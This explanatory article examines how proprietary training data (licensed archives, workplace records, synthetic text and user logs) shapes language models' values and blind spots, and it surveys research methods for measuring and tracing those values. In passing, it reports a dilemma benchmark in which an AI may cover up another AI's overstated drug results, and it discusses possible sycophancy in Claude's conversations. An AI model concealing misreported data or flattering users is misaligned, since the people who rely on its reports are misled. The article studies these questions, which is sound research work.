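# How proprietary training data shapes the values and blind spots of language models

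## What proprietary training data is and where it enters a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers give it an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit. They then train it further on examples and scores until it behaves like an assistant. Its opinions and habits come from this training rather than from code written line by line. The US companies OpenAI and Anthropic built ChatGPT and Claude, respectively, this way.

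Early language models were trained mostly on text from public web pages, and several developers published exact lists of what they had used. Developers now add proprietary data, which is training data that outsiders cannot inspect or freely obtain. It includes licensed archives, records of office work, text written by other models, and stored conversations with users. Training affects what a model favours and what it leaves out, so explaining a model's leanings requires knowing what it was trained on, and companies now keep much of that information private.

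### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program feeds the model a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books, code, licensed archives and some machine-written text. Nothing in this procedure marks a passage as true or decent. The model learns to predict a forum rant in the same way as an encyclopedia entry, and whichever appears more often influences it more. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not yet reliably answer questions.

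Midtraining is shorter than pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more selected body of text, typically mathematics, code, long documents and text the developer generated with another model for this purpose. A source too small to matter among the trillions of tokens in pretraining can make up a large part of midtraining.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with the desired answers. Hired specialists write some of these pairs, other models write many, and a developer can also take pairs from real conversations. The model learns from them what an assistant's answer looks like and when to refuse.

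In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would pick. They then use the scores to train the assistant, so the raters' taste enters it quite directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, the company hires crowd workers for this kind of "preference selection".

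The last stage is reinforcement learning with automatic graders. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model marks each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may run tests on code or check a legal memo against a written list of points to cover. The developer's data at this stage consists of tasks and marking schemes, while the model writes the text it learns from. For example, if the grader gives no marks for warning the client about a risk, training does not encourage the model to include that warning.

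Real training runs are messier than this list, and companies do not all use the same names or order. But developers treat the whole sequence as shaping behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the model's better conduct to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

### Values, blind spots and mixtures

A model value is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes, norms or viewpoints over others across many prompts. Suppose dozens of people ask a chatbot, each in their own words, whether to leave a secure job and start a business. If it nearly always leans towards keeping the job, the model has a value in this sense. One cautious answer would not be enough to show this. The term implies nothing about whether the model cares.

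A blind spot is a viewpoint, group or consideration that a model regularly omits or misjudges without signalling it. For example, when a tenant asks about mould in a rented bedroom, the model might suggest opening the windows and buying a dehumidifier without mentioning that the landlord may have a duty to fix the damp. If the answer had included a warning that it did not account for local housing law, the tenant would at least know to look it up.

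A data mixture is the set of sources in a training set and the weight of each. A small source can have a large weight if its examples are used repeatedly during training. Pretraining minimises a weighted average of errors, L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where L₁ is the model's average prediction error on the first source and w₁ is the fraction of training examples that come from it.

The best-known published data mixture is that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists the size, weight and number of passes for each of its five sources. The column of shares below is calculated from the sizes.

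| Source | Tokens available | Share of tokens available | Weight in training | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered (a free archive of web pages) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

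The number of passes is the weight times the length of training (300 billion tokens), divided by the size of the source. For Common Crawl that is 180 billion over 410 billion, or 0.44, so more than half of the filtered crawl played no part in training at all, while the model went over Wikipedia more than three times. A token of Wikipedia counted nearly eight times as much as a token of Common Crawl. This was deliberate: Brown and colleagues sampled the sources they thought better more often and accepted a little overfitting in exchange. (The WebText2 row doesn't quite work, incidentally. Its size and weight imply about 3.5 passes, not 2.9, and rounding can't explain the difference. An outsider can notice this only because the numbers are there.)

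People do confuse a dataset's size with its weight in training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, an essay from a non-profit that builds networks for sharing private data, puts Common Crawl at around 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3. Common Crawl made up about that share of the available text, but 60% of the text used in training.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) has a table similar to GPT-3's, in which a set of Reddit-linked pages with 14.8 billion tokens has more weight (19.3%) than a books collection with 25.7 billion (14.3%). By 2024, such tables had become less common. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024), which lists the full mixture for a small model, says that reports on other leading models often omit the sources and sampling weights, so open-source developers cannot reproduce them.

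In September 2026, OpenAI published two descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's training data. In the model card's section on data and training, OpenAI writes only one sentence about the data, stating that it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It names no sources and gives no dataset sizes or shares of the training mix. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which OpenAI produced for European regulators, gives the amount of text as over 10 trillion tokens, at least twenty times what GPT-3 had available. It also lists kinds of source, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl. It gives no shares either, so a reader can learn that conversations with ChatGPT may be in the training data but not whether they make up a thousandth of a training stage or a third of it.

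GPT-3, as published in 2020, had only a pretraining stage, so one table could cover all its data. A 2026 model would need a table for each stage, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to OpenAI. But the added stages would explain a longer and more complicated disclosure, and OpenAI has dropped the table altogether. Anthropic is about as brief. It describes the data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next version's card, found no meaningful change in the section on training data.

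### Four kinds of proprietary data

Licensed data is text, images or sound that a rightsholder lets a developer use under a contract, such as a news archive or a publisher's back catalogue. OpenAI's European summary is unclear about whether the company uses such data. Asked whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public material such as archives and metadata, or both. It ticked "yes" for private datasets from other third parties, which it describes only as covering diverse domains and contexts. Long licensed documents are best suited to pretraining and midtraining.

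Workplace data consists of records people produce while doing their jobs, such as emails, chat threads, support tickets, spreadsheets and internal code. A developer can buy these records from the companies that hold them, or pay professionals to make tasks that resemble their work. OpenAI confirms that it has paid "experienced professionals" to make such tasks, to improve how its models help with office work. These tasks are suited to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Connecting a firm's Slack or Google Drive to ChatGPT is also called "using company data", but the connection alone does not train the model, which can look up a document while it answers without any change to its parameters. OpenMined correctly cites this product as an example of AI moving towards private data.

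Synthetic data is training text that a model generated. It can enter at every stage, for example as rewritten web pages in pretraining or as model answers in fine-tuning. For Astra, OpenAI says it used three of its own earlier models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) to generate data, along with specialised internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. It used the specialised models where ordinary data was scarce, and lists instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety among the possible uses. The developer decides what to ask for and which outputs to keep, so synthetic data reflects the developer's choices as well as the tendencies of the model that generated it.

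User-interaction data, or user logs, consists of stored conversations with a deployed model, along with ratings and other signs of approval. It can supply requests for fine-tuning and comparisons for preference training. OpenMined puts ChatGPT's traffic at around 2.5 billion prompts a day. In the European form, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained Astra on users' interactions with that model, but "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The answers probably differ because Astra had no public users yet, while earlier models in the same products had many.

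These kinds of data overlap. Every chat log includes text written by a model, and professionals may well have used chatbots to help design practice tasks.

### What the word "proprietary" runs together

Calling training data proprietary can refer to what the text contains, how the developer selected and weighted it, or whether outsiders can see it. Only the content and the selection and weighting affect the model directly. The same article at the same weight has the same effect on training whether or not the public knows it was included. Secrecy limits what outsiders can find out, and it may also affect the model indirectly, since a developer might take less care over a mixture that nobody else will see.

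Selecting documents can introduce a preference that no single document contains. For example, WebText2, which made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix, collects pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes this threshold as a rough sign that people found the link interesting or useful. Someone could read every page without guessing that Reddit votes had determined the selection. Developers also choose how much weight to give each source. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports a trial of seven weightings of web text, books and news for Gopher, a model from the British laboratory DeepMind. The winning weighting, with 50% from DeepMind's own web collection and 30% from books, did well on four tests of text prediction. Those tests do not measure a model's values, so any effect the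 extra books had on Gopher's values was a side effect.

A newspaper archive that anyone can read in a browser still counts as proprietary data if only licensees may use it for training, because outsiders cannot freely obtain it for that purpose. This example is hypothetical, but websites can already refuse training use through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, and OpenAI designs its crawler to obey such refusals. Paywalls are a separate barrier, and Anthropic (2026) states in a training summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers respect them. The archive in this example has no paywall, so a researcher could read ten years of editorials and describe their slant. But the researcher would need a licence to train two small models, one with the archive and one without, and compare them. The licence does not change the newspaper's text, so it can change a model's values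 only by determining which newspapers are in the training set and how much of each.

A training mixture can be proprietary even when every document in it is public. Two companies could start from the same crawl and train noticeably different models, one with encyclopedias at 3% of its data and the other with personal blogs at 30%. If the second model favoured confession and self-help, a critic with access to every page would still not know whether the pages or their proportions were responsible. Training on public data therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders can explain what the model learned.

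A developer can also disclose a source's share of the training mix without releasing its text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The shares for Books1 and Books2 have been public since 2020, at 8% each, but *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI had not released the books themselves. Outsiders were therefore unable to read roughly a sixth of the training mix, even though GPT-3's table of sources is the field's standard example of disclosure.

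## How to measure a model's values and find its blind spots

Outsiders who cannot read the training data can still study the finished model's answers, and most research on model values does this. Researchers give models opinion surveys, make them choose between two actions, ask them the same question in different languages, or classify their responses to real users. The hard part is inferring stable values from the answers.

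### Opinion surveys

Pollsters have already asked thousands of people thousands of questions, so researchers can compare a model's answers with human ones. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They showed nine models each question with lettered answers and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next token. They left out refusals, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and compared the result with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

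The score for one question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers and W (the Wasserstein distance) is the average number of steps along the answer scale that separates the model's answers from the group's. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the neighbouring answer, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

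Of nine models from 2023, those tuned on human feedback leaned more towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than the base models did. All nine poorly matched the views of Mormons, widowed people and the over-65s. The tuned model text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. These models are now obsolete, but the results started a line of research.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) applies much the same scoring to Asian publics. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times and used the most common answer. They avoided the better-known World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and results in training. The models' answers were again closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious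 people. The gaps are modest, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims and 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares people's opinions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall match, at 0.745, and Mistral Large came second, but Wightman and colleagues note that both tend to answer at the midpoint of the scale. On a five-point scale, the middle answer is never more than two points from anyone's answer. The differences between groups mostly remained after a check for this tendency. The comparison also leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions, which weakens it as a test of values.

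The way a researcher elicits answers also matters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) separates the probabilities behind a model's own answer from the percentages it writes when asked how a group of people would answer. The written percentages come closer to real polls. But a model can predict how Bulgarians would answer without tending to answer that way itself, so a test that mixes the two measures will make models look more representative than they are.

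### Choices between two actions

One way to measure a model's values is to make it choose between them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 invented dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has overstated how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this supports truthfulness, while covering it up supports protecting the terminally ill children who depend on the drug. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The paper then ranks 16 values for each model by converting the wins into Elo ratings. As in chess, a win against a highly rated opponent earns more points.

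Asking the same models directly which value matters more gave a very different ranking from the dilemmas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. Across all 16 values, the two rankings had a slight negative correlation (−0.12 and −0.32). The dilemmas also showed differences between models that might otherwise look alike. Care for others ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

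Chiu and colleagues call these choices "revealed preferences", but that term seems too strong because the model is only answering a question about a story. Nobody has tested whether it would report the drug data if it were really running the trial. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values in them. Human raters checked 5% of the dilemmas and mostly agreed with the labels, but this check could not show which dilemmas were missing from the set.

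### The same question in another language

An English-only test can't show whether a model's answers about a war change with the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three current models to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 answers. Subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones gave a score from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

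Part of the spread may not be political. A model that barely understands a language will tend to rate both sets of statements alike, which moves its balance towards zero, and on this scale that looks like a move towards Russia. This could explain the result for Sango, but it is much less likely to explain those for Russian or Mandarin (−43), because models have plenty of text to learn from in both languages. Software made and checked the translations, so a loaded word in one language could also shift a score. The pattern alone can't show where a leaning came from. Chupilkin did not examine training text, though he cites a separate audit that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets.

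### Values in real conversations

All these tests use questions that researchers chose. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead studied real conversations with Claude. They sampled 700,000 from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer called for interpretation as well as facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values Claude expressed in each one. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't fit and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

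This produced 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23% of the conversations, while most values were rare and tied to a task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations. In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. This could be tact or sycophancy, and telling them apart requires a grader that checks whether the agreement was warranted.

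The method's great strength is that it uses real conversations, but it has no control group. No other model or person answered the same requests, so professionalism could be common because of the model's leanings or just because many people asked for help with business emails. The labels also come from the same family of models as the answers. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values accurate, which is good evidence for the labels Claude assigned but much weaker evidence that it didn't miss any. Outsiders can't repeat the study on new conversations because the logs are proprietary.

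### Finding what is missing

A blind spot is harder to measure than a value because the tester has to know what is missing. For example, a tester will notice that advice about a mouldy bedroom leaves out the landlord's duties only if they already know that landlords have duties. A survey covers only the considerations its writers included. A catalogue like that of Huang and colleagues lists what the model expressed, so it omits any consideration the model never raised, even though it draws on 308,210 conversations.

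A large and varied panel of people can supply some of that knowledge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each picked their favourite of four answers to everyday requests. A grieving person, for example, might prefer an answer that draws on their faith, or a secular one. People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 models tested on the same requests nearly always gave secular answers that stressed self-expression when they wrote in English, and their answers covered only 41% of the people's preferences. Asking a model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The models could therefore produce traditional answers when asked, but a user with the same blind spot wouldn't think to ask for them.

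The researchers still chose those dimensions in advance. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, avoid that by collecting human answers first and counting how many have a model answer close to them in meaning. If people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, make a swing or hold up trousers, and the model suggests nothing like holding up trousers, that answer is uncovered. A second, equally large group of people provides the benchmark. On three creative tasks, the second group covered about 89% of the first group's answers, while five fairly small open models averaged between 35% and 47%. The models fell furthest behind on unusual answers. These tasks weren't about values, but the same method could compare a chatbot's advice on mould with replies from tenants, landlords and housing lawyers. It would still miss anything that none of those people mentioned.

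Comparing models with each other takes less work. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 conflicts between values and used their disagreements to find gaps in developers' written rules. But this method can't reveal an omission that all twelve models share, such as leaving out the landlord.

How likely that is depends on how alike models are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to over 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers suggest that shared data suppliers or training on other models'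 text might explain this, but they couldn't find out because the training details are proprietary.

Those figures are less dramatic than they sound. Randomly paired answers in the study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, so low scores are expected. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original answers and found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Neither study has a matched set of human answers, so it is unclear whether models' answers are more alike than people's would be. Similarity is a reason to suspect that models share blind spots, but it doesn't identify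 any.

### Order and wording

Models can respond to the position of an answer as well as its content. Asking the question again with the options in a different order can reveal this, but repeating it in the same order won't. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that one model, tested on political comparisons, picked the same winner in 98.6% of exact repeats, but swapping the two options changed the winner in nearly 9% of pairs. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, but one of 23 percentage points in GPT-5 mini.

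In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model whether a city should spend spare money on A, a new bus line, or B, road repairs. The tester asks the question 100 times with A first and 100 times with B first.

| Order (invented numbers) | Picks A | Picks B | Picks whichever is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| B first | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 65% |

A tester who used only one order would report a clear preference, for buses with the first order or for roads with the second. The 30-point gap is over four times its standard error (6.7 points), so order almost certainly affects the answers. The average of 55% is a better estimate of the preference for the bus line, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%. Because that range includes an even split, the tester can't conclude that the model prefers either option. With 1,000 runs in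 each order and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 53–57%. The tester could then report a slight lean towards the bus line for this wording, assuming that coming first helps both options equally. The tester would need to find the same lean across many differently worded questions about transport before calling it a value.

Averaging over answer orders can make a model that ignores the questions look like a moderate. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied the Political Compass, a 62-question test that places people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10. Always picking the first answer gives a score of 4.36 towards authoritarian, purely because of how the test is built. Averaging over all four combinations of original and reversed answers and labels removed this false score, but it also puts a model that ignores the questions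 exactly in the centre. Their smallest model scored there. Researchers can help distinguish such a model from a real moderate by asking it to play a committed partisan. If it stays in the centre, it probably isn't responding to the content. The wording of the instructions and the answer format also moved the scores, so a single version of the test is weak evidence.

### Opinions that the question creates

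A forced-choice question can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. One sign of this is that the preference disappears when the model may answer freely or say "neither". *GYROval* (2026) describes a spot check of an earlier cultural test in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced. It also cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers moved towards random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Other studies in the same review found that models' leanings grew stronger or hardly changed without fixed options, so free text isn't automatically neutral.

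A model's preference can also be real in short answers but not carry over reliably to other kinds of answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values behind short choices made by five small open models with the order of the arguments in the models' long answers, and found only a weak correlation. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot gives advice should therefore test it on requests for advice.

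### Judges with leanings of their own

When a test produces thousands of free-text answers, another model usually scores them. According to research collected in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), these judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. They can also lean politically. For *PoliticsBench* (2026), researchers gave three judge models a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a balanced one as controls. The average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5 respectively, though the balanced answer should have scored near 0. Either the judges lean or the control wasn't fully balanced. The three judges agreed closely throughout the test, but this doesn't prove they are neutral, because they could share the same lean.

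These errors show up when a score changes with the judge or with a detail that shouldn't matter. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in conflict, rescored every answer with a judge from another company, hid the countries' names, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's scores. The main results held. Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either, since raters disagree most on questions of taste and value. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that judge models matched people less well where the raters' preferences diverged. A judge checked only on easy cases may therefore be least reliable on answers that involve a minority view.

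## How to test whether training data caused a value

Researchers can establish that a model has a value without knowing where it came from. Suppose the chatbot keeps advising people to stay in a secure job, and the checks for order, wording and judge all confirm this tendency. It could have learned caution from careers columns during pretraining, from cautious raters during preference training, or from a grader that penalized financial risk. To distinguish these causes, a researcher has to compare models, or copies of one model, that differ in a known way. The test is stronger when they have fewer other differences.

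Researchers use four main designs, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What researchers compare | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Opinions in the training text and opinions in the model's answers | Anything that affects both, or other text with similar opinions |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of one model from different points in its training | Everything that changed between the two copies, including the training method |
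| Matched training | Different base models after identical further training | Any difference between the base models, not just their data |
| Varied pretraining | Models pretrained from scratch on the same text except for one ingredient | Chance differences between training runs |

This ranking assumes that the studies are done with equal care. A pretraining experiment with one run per condition and a narrow test can provide weaker evidence than a thorough comparison of checkpoints.

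### Correlation between text and answers

Researchers can correlate a model's answers with its training data only if they can read the data, which rules out nearly every commercial model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models with public training sets: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled documents from five training sets, excluding code and mathematics collections, and used all of a sixth, a small set for preference training. This gave them roughly 145,000 to 474,000 documents per set. They then used two mid-sized language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

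More than nine in ten documents were neutral. In the four sets for pretraining and midtraining, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.66 to 2.55. OLMo's fine-tuning data had less political content but a higher ratio, 6.28, and the ratio in its preference data was 4.46. The true ratios may be higher, because on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

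To compare models with their training data, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. A training set's score is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. They scored the models on their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, including one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across 72 versions of the wording and instructions. The correlation between a training set's eight scores and the model's eight scores averaged 0.88. For example, most of the training sets leaned only weakly on law and order, and most of the models barely leaned on it. Pythia was the exception. Its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, probably because it gave so many invalid answers.

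Eight issues are few points for a correlation, and for Falcon the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A bigger problem is that the four pretraining and midtraining sets have nearly the same political profile, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's answers correlate at 0.92 with its own training set, and that set correlates at 0.96 with another, then the answers must correlate with the other set at 0.77 or more. OLMo's answers would therefore look as if they came from Falcon's training text, which OLMo's developers didn't use. It would be stronger evidence if a model's answers followed a training set with an unusual profile, such as one that mostly favours strict limits on migration.

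Ceron and colleagues call the link associative rather than causal. Their most useful evidence about causes comes from the OLMo base model, which already matched its pretraining text at 0.92. Fine-tuning and human raters came later, so they can't have created that match.

### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. If an early checkpoint already shows a tendency, data the model had not yet been trained on can't have caused it. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to social stereotypes in over 780 checkpoints. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as calling Italy full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, and counted how often a model gave the stereotype the higher probability.

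In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed fairly flat through midtraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the words in each stereotype appeared together in samples of the training text. These counts were unrelated to the model's preferences at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards, the model's preference tended to be stronger for pairs with a stronger association in the text. This is better evidence than a correlation over eight issues, because it compares many sentence pairs within one model and shows the link emerging during training.

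*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 open questions on topics such as abortion and immigration to checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers a lot, and quickly. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised neutrality by just 1 point and support for immigration by 15. The choice of dataset therefore caused the difference, but the two datasets differ in size, style and subject, so the comparison can't show which feature mattered.

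Preference training on a standard dataset then changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express much the same values, which gives the model little to learn from. They call the changes minimal, but that slightly understates them, since two of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

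The two studies of whether pretraining or fine-tuning set the values measured different things. A model can still assign a higher probability to stereotyped text while giving neutral answers to questions about the same group. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked for this kind of difference between internal representations and written output in one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

As a model reads text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, Tam found a direction in these numbers that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Tam then fed 84 unfinished sentences to the model before and after alignment training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turned it into an assistant, and measured where each sentence fell along that direction. The scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 before alignment training and from −0.01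 to 0.39 afterwards, so the range shrank more than fourfold. The model's writing changed accordingly. Asked to continue a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model wrote in the foundation's own voice about free enterprise and limited government, while the aligned model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

The aligned model still had the partisan direction. Tam argues that alignment training cut the link between this direction and the text the model writes, because boosting individual political features made the base model partisan but left the aligned model balanced. In Tam's earlier work, however, pushing the aligned model along the whole direction reversed its stance on some prompts, so the link seems weakened rather than cut. Tam also studied only one model, and because the direction was fitted to the aligned version, the base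 model's scores don't translate neatly into left and right. Still, a tester who saw only the aligned model's answers would not know the direction existed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also had separate internal directions for moral categories such as authority and loyalty after pretraining, and that later training rearranged these directions but did not create them.

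Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training can be a good way to find when a model acquired a value, and researchers also use it to trace sycophancy. It is less useful for identifying the cause, because moving from pretraining to fine-tuning changes the format of the examples, the learning rate and often the training objective along with the data.

### Matched training

If two models still differ after identical further training, the cause must lie in the models the researchers started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues applied this logic to reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it could keep some of that model's leanings as well as reflect the raters' choices.

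One study first examined ten leading public reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then checked how each model ranked two groups of words from psychology. Agency words are about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words are about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

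The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if it reflects a preference. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so the two groups overlapped considerably. Both groups had more communion than agency words, on average, among their ten top-scoring words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, and the Gemma-based models averaged five and zero.

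These ten reward models came from various developers who used various data, so this part of the study is still a correlation. To trace the difference back to the language models underneath, Christian and colleagues treated the gap between two models as if it were a reward. In preference training, a developer rewards some answers from a model, π₁, and penalises it for straying too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is a new model, π₂, in which the probability of each answer y to a prompt x has been multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives the implicit reward:

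r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

π₂(y|x) is the probability that the second model gives answer y to prompt x, and c(x) is constant for each prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers to that prompt rank. An answer has a high implicit reward if the second model gives it more often than the first does. The formula describes the reward that would have trained the first model into the second, even if no one actually trained it that way.

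Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma answers "love" 40% of the time and "freedom" 10% of the time, and Llama does the reverse. Going from Gemma to Llama, the log ratio is log 4, or 1.39, for "freedom" and −1.39 for "love". Raw log ratios overstate the importance of answers that both models almost never give. If a stray symbol has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama, its log ratio is 6.9, far higher than that of "freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "freedom" a score of about 0.35 and the symbol a score of practically zero.

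With the real models, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with model size. The smallest Gemma and a small Llama differed in the same way before any chat training, so the difference most likely comes from pretraining.

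In the final, matched experiment, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from the chat-tuned versions of those two small models, using identical settings and the same human preferences. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed constant. On a second dataset, they tried between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That amount was not enough for models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. A pair of reward models from another research group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences, although that group's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write and might also preserve its leanings.

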